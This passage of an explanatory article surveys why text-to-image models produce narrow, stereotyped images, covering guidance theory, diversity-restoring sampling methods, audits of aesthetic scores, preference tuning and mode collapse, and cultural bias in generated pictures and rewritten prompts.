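| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 76% |
| 12 | 99% | 81% |

The zero-noise image now falls inside the gabled cluster, at about 7.3 when g = 3. It is a conventional house with exaggerated features, and the other samples move closer to it.

Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that guidance cannot shrink all the samples to a single picture. However large g becomes, the weight W falls off no faster than a bell curve as wide as one of the original clusters. Rarer kinds of image can still become very uncommon, because the clusters move apart as g grows and even a wide bell curve can give a distant cluster very little weight. In the house example, the flat roofs drop to 19% at g = 12 and would keep declining at higher settings.

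The researchers call their assumption of equal spread unrealistic, since images without a prompt should vary more than images with one. The formula also leaves out the errors that real networks make, so experiments are needed to test whether real models behave this way.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion and FLUX

Pfrommer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, the much newer FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and two smaller models that they trained on ImageNet. For each prompt, such as "a ceramic teapot on a wooden table", they generated 10,000 images at each guidance scale, using the same starting noise at every scale. They then sorted the images for each prompt into clusters.

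To look for magnification, they drew a line from the average image without a prompt to the centre of each cluster at g = 12. As guidance rose, images moved outward along these lines but showed no overall movement in random directions. Some of this outward movement was inevitable, because the images at g = 12 defined the lines. The stronger evidence is that high guidance made the distribution within each cluster lopsided, with a longer tail on the side facing the unprompted average, as the weight W predicts.

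The zero-noise image was harder to test because real networks are not trained on empty starting images and turned them into flat or striped pictures. The researchers therefore removed the coarse patterns from the starting noise and left the fine grain. As they removed more of the coarse patterns, the pictures converged on a centred, conventional composition. Ordinary guided samples also came to resemble this prototype as guidance increased, though some variation remained.

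They then checked whether the prototype predicts which kind of image dominates. They wrote 54 prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal that faces left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept the 29 prompts for which FLUX.2-klein produced both outcomes reasonably often at g = 1, and generated 512 images per prompt at each of five guidance scales. A vision-language model classified the images. They based each prediction on eight prototype images at g = 12 and counted it only if all eight showed the same outcome.

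The predicted outcome became more common as guidance rose, though the other outcome still sometimes appeared at g = 12. The main chart shows the five prompts with the largest increases among those that started nearly even, so it doesn't show how large a typical shift is. But the direction of the shift is good evidence for the theory. An animal facing left fits the prompt as well as one facing right, so better prompt-following can't explain why guidance would favour one of them.

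Guidance can also affect products that no longer run two predictions per step. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that developers routinely train a faster network to imitate a guided one, and the new network reproduces any skew. Autoregressive image generators also commonly use guidance. Outsiders cannot change the guidance scale or turn guidance off in closed products such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro, so how much it contributes to the similarity of their images remains unknown.

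### When guidance acts

Jin and colleagues assume that the images for a prompt form several clusters, and they explain the loss of variety by dividing sampling into three stages.

While noise is strong, the network can predict only the average of all the clusters, and guidance moves samples faster toward a magnified version of that average. In the house example, gabled roofs are more common, so the average lies closer to them and more samples begin to drift that way. As the noise falls, the clusters separate, and each sample moves toward the nearest one. Jin and colleagues prove that samples can still reach the rarer cluster at every guidance scale, but by then few are close enough to do so. In the last stage, guidance pulls the samples within a cluster closer together, so their fine details become more alike.

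In both theories, rarer kinds of image are lost because of a pull toward a central point, but the theories differ about variation within a cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that each cluster is as wide as the distribution without a prompt, so nothing squeezes the samples together late in the process. Jin and colleagues assume narrower clusters, and guidance then does squeeze the samples together at that stage. Their assumption is more realistic, since a prompt rules out most images.

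Jin and colleagues tested the early stage with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean." With strong guidance at the start, most of the bathrooms had large windows and the same cool colours. With weak guidance at the start and strong guidance later, the layouts and colours varied more. For the late stage, they took half-finished pictures of a futuristic city, added small random changes and completed them. The average squared difference between the results was 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout, but 0.0025 when guidance became strong near the end. Flying cars, for example, were nearly identical from one picture to the next. These are single examples, but they match the theory's predictions of when each kind of loss occurs.

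The theory suggests a schedule in which guidance starts weak, peaks in the middle and ends weak. The table compares this schedule with constant guidance when the sampler uses only ten network evaluations. ImageReward automatically estimates how much people would like an image. Higher diversity scores mean more varied images.

| Guidance scale | Saturation, constant | Saturation, schedule | Diversity, constant | Diversity, schedule | ImageReward, constant | ImageReward, schedule |
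|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.197 | 1.066 | 1.092 | 0.894 | 0.859 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.229 | 1.101 | 1.158 | 0.806 | 0.935 |
| 7 | 0.513 | 0.263 | 1.105 | 1.196 | 0.553 | 0.950 |
| 9 | 0.574 | 0.298 | 1.081 | 1.223 | 0.223 | 0.932 |

With constant guidance, colour saturation doubled between scales 3 and 9. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the early stage, because the magnified average lies farther from zero and moves the image's values away from zero too. Large steps make the problem worse. At scale 9, saturation fell from 0.574 to 0.476 when the number of evaluations rose to 20, which made each step smaller.

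With constant guidance, diversity scores barely changed between scales 3 and 9, which does not fit the simple account that stronger guidance reduces diversity. Perhaps most of the loss had already occurred by scale 3. The sharp fall in ImageReward also suggests that images at high scales are damaged, and they may differ from each other in ways that the diversity score counts as variety.

The schedule at scale 9 gave more varied images than constant guidance at scale 3, with similar saturation and a slightly higher ImageReward. Its advantage therefore does not come only from using less guidance. But its gain in diversity over constant guidance at scale 9 shrank from 0.142 to 0.030 when the number of sampling steps doubled, so the schedule helps most with few steps.

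### Recovering variety during sampling

Lowering the guidance scale is the simplest remedy, though it somewhat reduces image quality and the match to the prompt. It would not restore all the lost variety, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a narrower range of images in newer models even with the scale fixed at 2. Some of the loss must happen during training, and rewards for attractive images are one possible cause. Other remedies make the images in a set differ more from one another without changing the trained network.

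*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the starting noise. The program generates four images for a prompt and scores the set for variety and quality. It then calculates how small changes to the noise would affect these scores, changes the noise accordingly and repeats. A penalty keeps the noise at the strength the network was trained on.

The coarse patterns of the noise changed most. This agrees with Pfrommer and colleagues' observation that the pictures converged without those patterns. The result also suggested starting with "pink" noise, whose coarse patterns are stronger than usual. This increased variety a little without any optimisation, so it took less computation.

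*Don't Settle at the Mode!* instead changes the signals inside the network. FLUX.1-dev processes an image through 57 blocks, and the researchers found that adding random noise to the signals between blocks made the images more varied. Their method, feature self-guidance, generates eight images together and pushes the images' signals apart after the second block, early in sampling, when the layout is set. It then runs the altered signals through the same block again to bring them back toward values the network can handle, and blends the two versions.

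Lee and colleagues also adjust the starting noise, but they measure variety with a determinant. For two images with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For larger sets, it also approaches 0 when one image is nearly a combination of the others, a kind of repetition that barely affects a sum over pairs. A second term keeps each image close to what its original noise would have produced.

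The table shows variety and quality before and after each remedy. HPSv2 estimates human preference and CLIPScore measures the match to the prompt.

| Remedy | Model | Images per set | Vendi score | Quality or prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimisation | SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 2.00 → 4.00 | HPSv2 0.284 → 0.292 |
| Noise optimisation | FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 2.01 → 2.75 | HPSv2 0.304 → 0.293 |
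| Pink noise alone | FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 2.01 → 2.21 | HPSv2 0.304 → 0.297 |
| Feature self-guidance | FLUX.1-dev | 8 | 2.77 → 3.57 | CLIPScore 32.43 → 32.05 |
| Determinant maximisation | SDXL | 3 | 2.86 → 2.89 | ImageReward 0.778 → 0.744 |
| Determinant maximisation | Stable Diffusion 3 | 5 | 4.25 → 4.40 | ImageReward 1.050 → 1.011 |

Vendi scores are not comparable across these studies because each measured similarity differently. SDXL-Turbo's sets of four images reached the maximum score of 4, but this overstates the improvement because the optimiser worked directly on a closely related measure. The score on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference that the optimiser did not use, still rose substantially, from 0.262 to 0.457, and the quality score did not fall. FLUX.1-schnell gained less variety and lost a little quality.

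These methods add different amounts of time. Using pink noise and a simpler measure of variety, Harrington and colleagues got more variety from SDXL-Turbo in six rounds of optimisation, or about 2 seconds, than a rival method that took 11 seconds to choose four images from 64 candidates. Feature self-guidance raised the time for FLUX.1-dev from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds. Choosing eight images from 128 candidates gave slightly more variety and a better match to the prompt, but took 4.55 seconds. Restricting guidance to part of the sampling process, which is similar to Jin and colleagues' schedule, added no time but raised the Vendi score only from 2.77 to 2.88.

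The gains from determinant maximisation look small, and a simpler method achieves most of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version by Lee and colleagues that added up the similarities between pairs scored 4.801, against 4.802 for the determinant. The extra variety was of some practical use, however. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise pet breeds from one real photograph and 16 generated images per breed, its accuracy was 54.2% with images from their method and 52.2% with ordinary generated images.

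All three methods aim to make images differ from each other, not to match the range found in reality. Houses pushed as far apart as possible might even have roofs that no builder would attempt. The methods also need access to the starting noise or the inside of the network, which users of closed products don't have. And because they compare images within a set, they don't add variety when different people each request a single picture of a house.

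## Training models on what people find attractive

Developers use judgments of what people find attractive at two stages of training. While assembling the training images, they can score each one for attractiveness and drop those with low scores. After the main training, they can use preference tuning to reward the model for pictures that people like. Both could help explain why newer models produce a narrower range of images even at low guidance scales.

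### An aesthetic score and the people behind it

LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021, compiles huge public collections of captioned web images. It also released a small network that predicts how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced how LAION built this predictor and audited its scores.

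About 60% of the 428,632 images used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, where a typical photograph had about 200 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, a set meant to improve scores for images that contain text. Most pictures outside the contest had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose how to weight the three collections by what he called his "subjective taste".

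The contest votes compared photographs on a set theme, and entries on themes such as fear tended to score lower. A predictor trained on these votes may therefore give a frightening picture a lower score because of its subject. Averaging the votes also hides disagreement. A photograph that half the voters give a 9 and half give a 3 has the same average as one that everyone gives a 6. The photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

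Taylor and colleagues scored the 81,444 works in WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. They checked which works scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high-quality" images.

| Works in WikiArt | Number | Median score | Share at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
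| Illustrations | 1,902 | 5.36 | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

The median cityscape scores only 0.07 higher than the median portrait, yet cityscapes are more than twice as likely to pass. A strict threshold can greatly change the mix of images even when typical scores are close. Filtering this collection at 6.5 would raise the share of cityscapes from 6% to about 23% and remove every abstract painting. It would keep 208 of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but only one of the 762 by Picasso.

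Only 177 of the 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces a Western view of art. But as they acknowledge, the medium explains part of the result, because photographs of three-dimensional objects score low. Only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5.

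The audit also covered LAION's own filtered collection, which contains about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5. Captions that mention women were overrepresented among images scoring 6.5 or above, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. Krea, which develops image models, describes a similar bias in a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). It reports that the predictor favours images of women, bright images, blurry backgrounds and soft textures.

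Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's filtered collection. Researchers still use the predictor to measure the quality of generated images, as in *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026). The predictor's influence on current commercial models is unknown, because many developers no longer disclose their training data. The audit doesn't measure how much the filter changes a generator's pictures, which would require training the same model with and without the filter.

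Developers can filter less strictly. For the 2026 model described in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues used quality scores only to remove extremely poor images. They argue that the usual filters would reject a blurry photograph even if the blur was an artistic choice.

### From votes to a reward

Preference tuning usually starts with people comparing images made from the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each image a score r. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, which Krea 2 also uses, the chance that someone prefers image A to image B is

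1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If gabled houses score 0.2 higher than flat-roofed ones, 55% of people will choose the gabled house. Developers then train the generator to produce higher-scoring images.

The scores can reflect preferences that have little to do with image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real faces, people tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, including when they were asked to judge image quality. They rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings.

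The researchers then edited 40 facial features one at a time and scored the results with five reward models. For four of the five, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters emphasized personal taste the least. Fine-tuning on such scores made generated faces younger and more feminine. According to Mannering and colleagues, most open-weight models on LMArena, a popular public leaderboard, have had some form of preference tuning.

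Data selection can further narrow the range of images a reward model scores highly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the developers of HPSv3, a widely used reward model, accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time. The developers then trained the model only on image pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering removes noise, but also images that people disagree about.

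### How a small preference becomes a large majority

A reward of 0.2 for gabled roofs reflects only a slight preference, but tuning can turn it into a near monopoly. Suppose each kind of image i has share p_i before tuning, share q_i afterwards, and average reward r_i. Developers often add a penalty of strength b for moving away from the original model, so that tuning maximises

Σ q_i r_i − b Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

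The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they change. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one kind of image to another brings no gain. This means that r_i − b ln(q_i / p_i) must have the same value for every kind. Solving for q_i gives

q_i ∝ p_i exp(r_i / b)

The same formula applies to individual images, with the tuned distribution proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/b). For houses that start at 60% gabled and 40% flat, a reward advantage of 0.2 for gables has these effects:

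| Penalty strength b | Gabled | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

Preference tuning can strengthen a model's default or replace it, because it favours whichever kind of image scores higher, even if another kind is more common. If flat roofs scored 0.2 higher, their share would rise from 40% to 83% at b = 0.1. If both kinds scored the same, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

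Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, derive what happens during training without a penalty. If w_k is the current share of kind k, r_k its average reward and r̄ the average reward over all images, then

dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r̄)

Kinds with above-average rewards grow and the others shrink until only the best-rewarded kind remains. Solving this equation shows that, at least in this idealised model, stopping after a training time t without a penalty gives the same mixture as using a penalty of strength 1/t. In the house example, gables reach 92% at t = 10 and 99% at t = 20.

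Real training doesn't follow these formulas exactly, and two methods can reach almost the same reward while losing very different amounts of variety. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its LAION aesthetic score, using several methods that penalise departures from the original model. Their own method reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with a diversity score of 0.53. A rival method reached 7.80 with a diversity score of 0.24, and its images matched their prompts much less well.

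### Near-identical faces after tuning

Liu and colleagues studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method adapted from language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes images with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

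Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny preference matter. In a group of six gabled and four flat-roofed houses that differ in no other way, the gabled ones get +0.82 and the flat ones −1.22, whether the gap in reward is 0.2 or 0.002. In practice, other differences between the images would add to the standard deviation and weaken the effect.

Researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev using either PickScore or HPSv3 as the reward model. During ordinary GRPO training, image quality rose while variety fell. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", the tuned model produced images with nearly identical expressions and camera angles.

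To reduce mode collapse, DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for rare kinds of image. It sorts the images for each prompt into clusters by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the total number of images and n is the number in that image's cluster. With nine gabled houses and one flat-roofed house, the bonus is about 1.05 for each gabled house and 3.16 for the flat-roofed one, before weighting. The bonus encourages an even split between clusters rather than the proportions in the training photographs.

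DiverseGRPO also changes when the penalty applies. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual penalty is divided by the amount of random noise added at each step, so it is weakest early, when the layout forms. DiverseGRPO removes this division for the first four steps, then drops the penalty. Kang and colleagues also protect the early steps by giving the reward less influence there.

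DiverseGRPO's images were 14% to 19% more varied than those from ordinary GRPO, with similar or slightly better quality scores. These figures overstate the advantage over GRPO as normally used, because the researchers left the penalty out of the ordinary version, saying it slowed improvement. They also measured variety with DreamSim, the same network that determines the clusters for the bonus. DiverseGRPO needs extra computation to compare and cluster the images, and extending the early penalty to more steps adds more for little gain.

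### When a tuned model forgets styles

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "preference mode collapse" for tuning that makes images converge on a narrow, high-scoring look. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- Faces: prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. The score is the average similarity between the faces, so lower is better.
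- Style: prompts name one of 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of the stylistic range of real paintings the images cover.
- Layout: prompts ask for two to five objects. The score measures how much the positions of the objects differ between images for the same prompt.
- Tone: prompts ask for particular levels of brightness, contrast or saturation. The score measures how widely these values vary.

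Most of these prompts explicitly ask for the variety, so a low score usually means the model fails to produce what the prompt specifies.

The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev with four methods, using HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3, as the reward. D²-Align is their own method. GenEval measures how well images match their prompts.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Reward | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
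|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward but lost about three-quarters of the original model's style coverage. When 20 evaluators chose which version best showed the requested range of tones, they picked the original 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

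D²-Align corrects the reward before tuning the generator. The researchers noticed that HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such an image. Instead of choosing words by hand, they learn a direction v in the reward model's numerical representation of prompts. They add v to the representation e of a prompt to get e₊, subtract it to get e₋, and compare images with

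e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

In a blind comparison of the five versions on 100 prompts, evaluators picked D²-Align's image as the best overall 48.2% of the time. The method needs 3,000 extra training steps to learn the direction, and it reaches a lower final reward than either GRPO method.

The correction may not fully explain the preserved variety. D²-Align and SRPO each tuned the generator for only 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods used 300. Steps in different methods are not equivalent, but less tuning may also explain why both kept more variety. SRPO's images even varied more than the original model's in faces, style and layout, so preference tuning does not always narrow a model's range.

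### The prompt rewriter and the fast version

Developers can also tune the prompt rewriter on people's taste. Lee, Millon and colleagues trained Krea 2's rewriter with rewards for the quality of the resulting images. They warn that such a rewriter can settle into a single safe style, so they also rewarded visual differences between images in the same group. When they tried phasing out this second reward during training, the images quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it throughout.

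Many models also have a fast version made by distillation, in which a student network learns to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in dozens. For Krea 2, this optional stage comes after preference tuning, so the student can inherit narrowing from both the tuning and guidance. Distillation itself may also reduce variety, depending on the method. Rassin and colleagues found a clear drop for SDXL-Turbo and almost none for SDXL-LCM.

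### The case for preference tuning

Many people who ask for a picture of a house want one attractive picture. They never see the others the model might have made, so a loss of variety matters little to them, but a crooked wall or a muddy sky spoils the only picture they get. Lee, Millon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small set of highly attractive images improved Krea 2's overall quality and reduced problems with oversaturated colours and texture. A model without such training would produce more varied images, but some of the variation would be flaws.

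Tuning can also make a model follow prompts better if the reward measures that directly, as Rapidata's wine-glass ratings did. Krea 2's training breaks each prompt into requirements that a program can check, and separately rewards legible text and avoiding errors such as extra fingers. Its developers say the checklist makes the model better at meeting detailed requests.

Rewarding a model only for attractive images can make it worse at following prompts. All four tuned versions of FLUX.1-dev scored lower than the original on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts. When Chen and colleagues added a reward for matching the prompt, the Flow-GRPO version's GenEval score rose from 0.517 to 0.636 and its style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133. Both stayed below the original's, but the gains show that part of the decline came from leaving prompt matching out of the reward.

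The conflict is sharpest when someone asks for an unattractive picture. Mannering and colleagues gave PixArt-α, an open model, the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPS-v2.1 score. The faces' average attractiveness, estimated by another network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Guo and colleagues show a similar failure with a prompt for a badly lit, noisy picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that matched the request and 11.56 to a cleaner one that did not.

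One alternative is to tune a model toward a particular taste instead of an average of many. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents such an "opinionated" model as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". Each such model could still produce a narrow range of images, but people could choose between models with different styles. Someone who wants variety from a single model would still depend on its developers to reward variety during training.

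## Stereotypes of places, peoples and cultural forms

A model's default image of a group of people can misrepresent them. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) generated 2,000 pictures of Iranian people with each of three models, using a prompt that mentioned only the nationality. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) included a turban in 69% of its pictures, while the researchers' figures indicate that 0.2% of Iranians wear one.

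### What counts as a stereotype

A stereotype is a feature that people associate with a group or place and that the pictures show more often than it occurs there. Dehdashtian and colleagues turn the second half of this definition into a score:

score = max(0, share in the images − share in the world)

A feature counts as a stereotype if its score reaches a chosen margin. The score measures skew only in the direction of the social association. People tend to assume that doctors are men, so a model that drew nearly all doctors as women would be inaccurate but would score zero for this stereotype.

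A default need not be a stereotype. If a model gave 80% of the Iranians it depicts a blue shirt, the default would be strong and wrong, but nobody associates blue shirts with Iran. Many researchers instead measure bias as a departure from an even split. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an unbiased model would have to put turbans on half of the Iranians it depicts.

Some stereotyped features are also common in reality. In the United States, 96% of construction workers are men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 pictures of construction workers with each of four Stable Diffusion models, and each model produced 97 to 100 pictures of men. These results are almost as far from an even split as possible, but the stereotype scores are only 1 to 4 points because the real share is already so high. Even a model that matched the real share would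 produce 100 men in a set of 100 pictures about once in 60 attempts.

The table applies both measures to cases from the two studies, in percentage points.

| Feature | Model | In the world | In the images | Distance from an even split | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers who are men | SDXL | 96% | 97% | 47 | 1 |
| Indians who wear a turban | Stable Diffusion 2 | 2% | 2.2% | 47.8 | 0.2 |
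| Mexicans with a moustache | FLUX.1-dev | 25% | 84.7% | 34.7 | 59.7 |
| Iranians who wear a turban | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.2% | 69% | 19 | 68.8 |
| Nurses who are women | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87% | 65% | 15 | 0 |

The two cases farthest from an even split are the two most accurate. The stereotype score for nurses is zero because the model drew too few women, and the score does not count errors that run against the stereotype.

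The score depends on an accurate estimate of how common a feature is in the real world. Dehdashtian and colleagues give 50% as the real share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero, which is very unlikely to be a measurement. FLUX.1-dev put sombreros on 58.6% of the Mexicans it generated, so its score is only 8.6, which looks harmless. If the true share is 1%, the score is 57.6. The researchers also had a language model list the features to test, so they would have missed any stereotype it left out.

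### Adding a nationality to a doctor

Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78% of doctors as men, compared with 93% for both Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX.1-dev. Its share of men rose to 98% when the prompt asked for an Indian doctor and to 100% for an Iranian doctor. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 3's developers had balanced the training images of doctors after public criticism. Developers can't do this for every combination of job and nationality. The comparison shows that adding a nationality to the prompt can undo the improvement, but not how large the stereotype is, because it doesn't include the real share of men among Indian or Iranian doctors.

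The researchers also found that countries with more internet users had lower average stereotype scores, from Iran (78 million) through Mexico (97 million) to India (881 million). Image models may well caricature countries with few photographs online, but this is weak evidence for it, because the researchers compared only three countries and tested different features for each.

When they tracked one picture of an Iranian during sampling, they found that the beard and apparent age took shape in the first three steps and the gender around the seventh, and that little changed after the twentieth. The model's first estimate of the final image looked like a bearded person in a turban even when the finished picture showed neither a beard nor a turban. This fits how sampling works, because the first estimate is roughly the mean of everything the model might draw for the prompt.

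### Bacon and eggs, or national costume

Those prompts all named a nationality, but prompts that name no place tend to produce Western pictures. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter et al., 2025) reports on workshops in which 34 people from at least 14 countries tried Google's Gemini. Prompts for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs, while getting a north-east Indian breakfast took several rounds of prompting. Some participants accepted that a vague request needs a default but didn't see why it should always be Western.

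Researchers had described the same default in earlier models. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts, and the researchers tested 120 of them on versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Imagen and Parti. Each participant then discussed four images for each of four or five prompts. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking Christian churches, and a prompt for a toddler in a marketplace produced a white child in a Western grocery shop.

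The participants also noticed that, just as images defaulted to the West, images of South Asia defaulted to India and images of India to one part of the country. The "South Asian family" wore clothes that Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants recognised as Indian, and pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text. "Indian food" and "Indian women" came out as northern and upper-caste.

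When a prompt names a place, models fill the picture with the same few stereotypes of it. A Pakistani participant who prompted for people spending their day in Peshawar hoped to see the markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got a dusty street with a few rickshaws. In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, all the men wore the traditional shalwar kameez and most had prayer caps, although Western clothes are common there. When prompted for a Dalit family (from the bottom of the caste hierarchy) celebrating Diwali, the models drew an upper-caste celebration.

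In a later part of their study, Kiden and colleagues began to measure how often this happens, which Qadri and colleagues did not set out to do. They used Gemini to generate three images for each of 13 prompts per country, covering eight countries and producing 312 images in all. A member of the research team from each country and two or three other people from the same country rated the images.

The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and found half of those demeaning. Images of birthday parties were the worst affected. The Irish ones had leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags associated with St Patrick's Day. Mexican evaluators attributed Day of the Dead decorations to the film *Coco*, and Korean evaluators recognised scenes from television dramas. In five of the eight groups, evaluators said the clothes came from their culture but were too heavily patterned for everyday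 wear.

How much a stereotype bothers people depends on what it implies. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture and called none of them demeaning, since Switzerland uses the same idealised image to attract tourists. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of theirs demeaning. Their pictures showed poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator feared they would put visitors off.

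These percentages are rough. Raters within the Nigerian and South Korean groups agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. In the Swiss group, only the one German speaker noticed that a supposedly Swiss man was wearing Bavarian lederhosen. The evaluators judged whether a picture looked stereotyped to them, not how common its features are.

Captions may explain both why models default to Western images and why they draw stereotypes when a prompt names a country. Suppose people in some country post 100 photographs of breakfast, 20 of a traditional dish and 80 of toast. They name the country in 80% of the captions for the traditional dish, because the dish is the point of the picture, but in only 10% of the captions for toast. Then 16 of the 24 photographs that name the country, or 67%, show the traditional dish. Most of the toast joins the photographs captioned just "breakfast",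 which come largely from richer countries with more photographs online. A model that learned these captions perfectly would usually draw a Western breakfast when the prompt names no country and a traditional one when it names this country. Neither study checked this explanation against training captions. It applies Rassin and colleagues' yellow-banana explanation to countries. If it is right, guidance would strengthen the stereotypes by amplifying whatever the country's name makes more likely.

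### What the prompt rewriter adds

All of these people judged finished pictures, which in a commercial product also reflect how the system rewrote the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the rewritten text. They wrote 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", then added a place to each one and translated it into a language of that place, for 31 combinations of place and language. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 between January 2025 and April 2026.

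Their first measure compares the rewrite for a place with the rewrite for the same prompt without one. A language network turns each text into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning, and the score is

1 − cos(e without a place, e with a place)

A score of 0 means naming the place changed nothing. The United States had the lowest scores, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and the United Kingdom came next. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 on DALL-E 3. A living room generated without a location is therefore closest to an American one. Language may explain part of the gap, because the prompts without a place were in English, as were the American and British ones.

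The second measure, for flattening, averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. A place with shares of 20% and 90% would score 0.55, the same score as Finland with Swedish prompts on GPT-Image-1.5. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Few of the words added for them were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of their prompts, whatever the subject.

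For Finland these words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", which the rewriters added even to prompts about advertising, politics or family life. Switzerland got "chalet" and "fondue", Egypt "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". All three systems, which came from two companies, added the same kinds of words. Rich European countries were surprisingly among the most stereotyped, which a shortage of photographs online can hardly explain.

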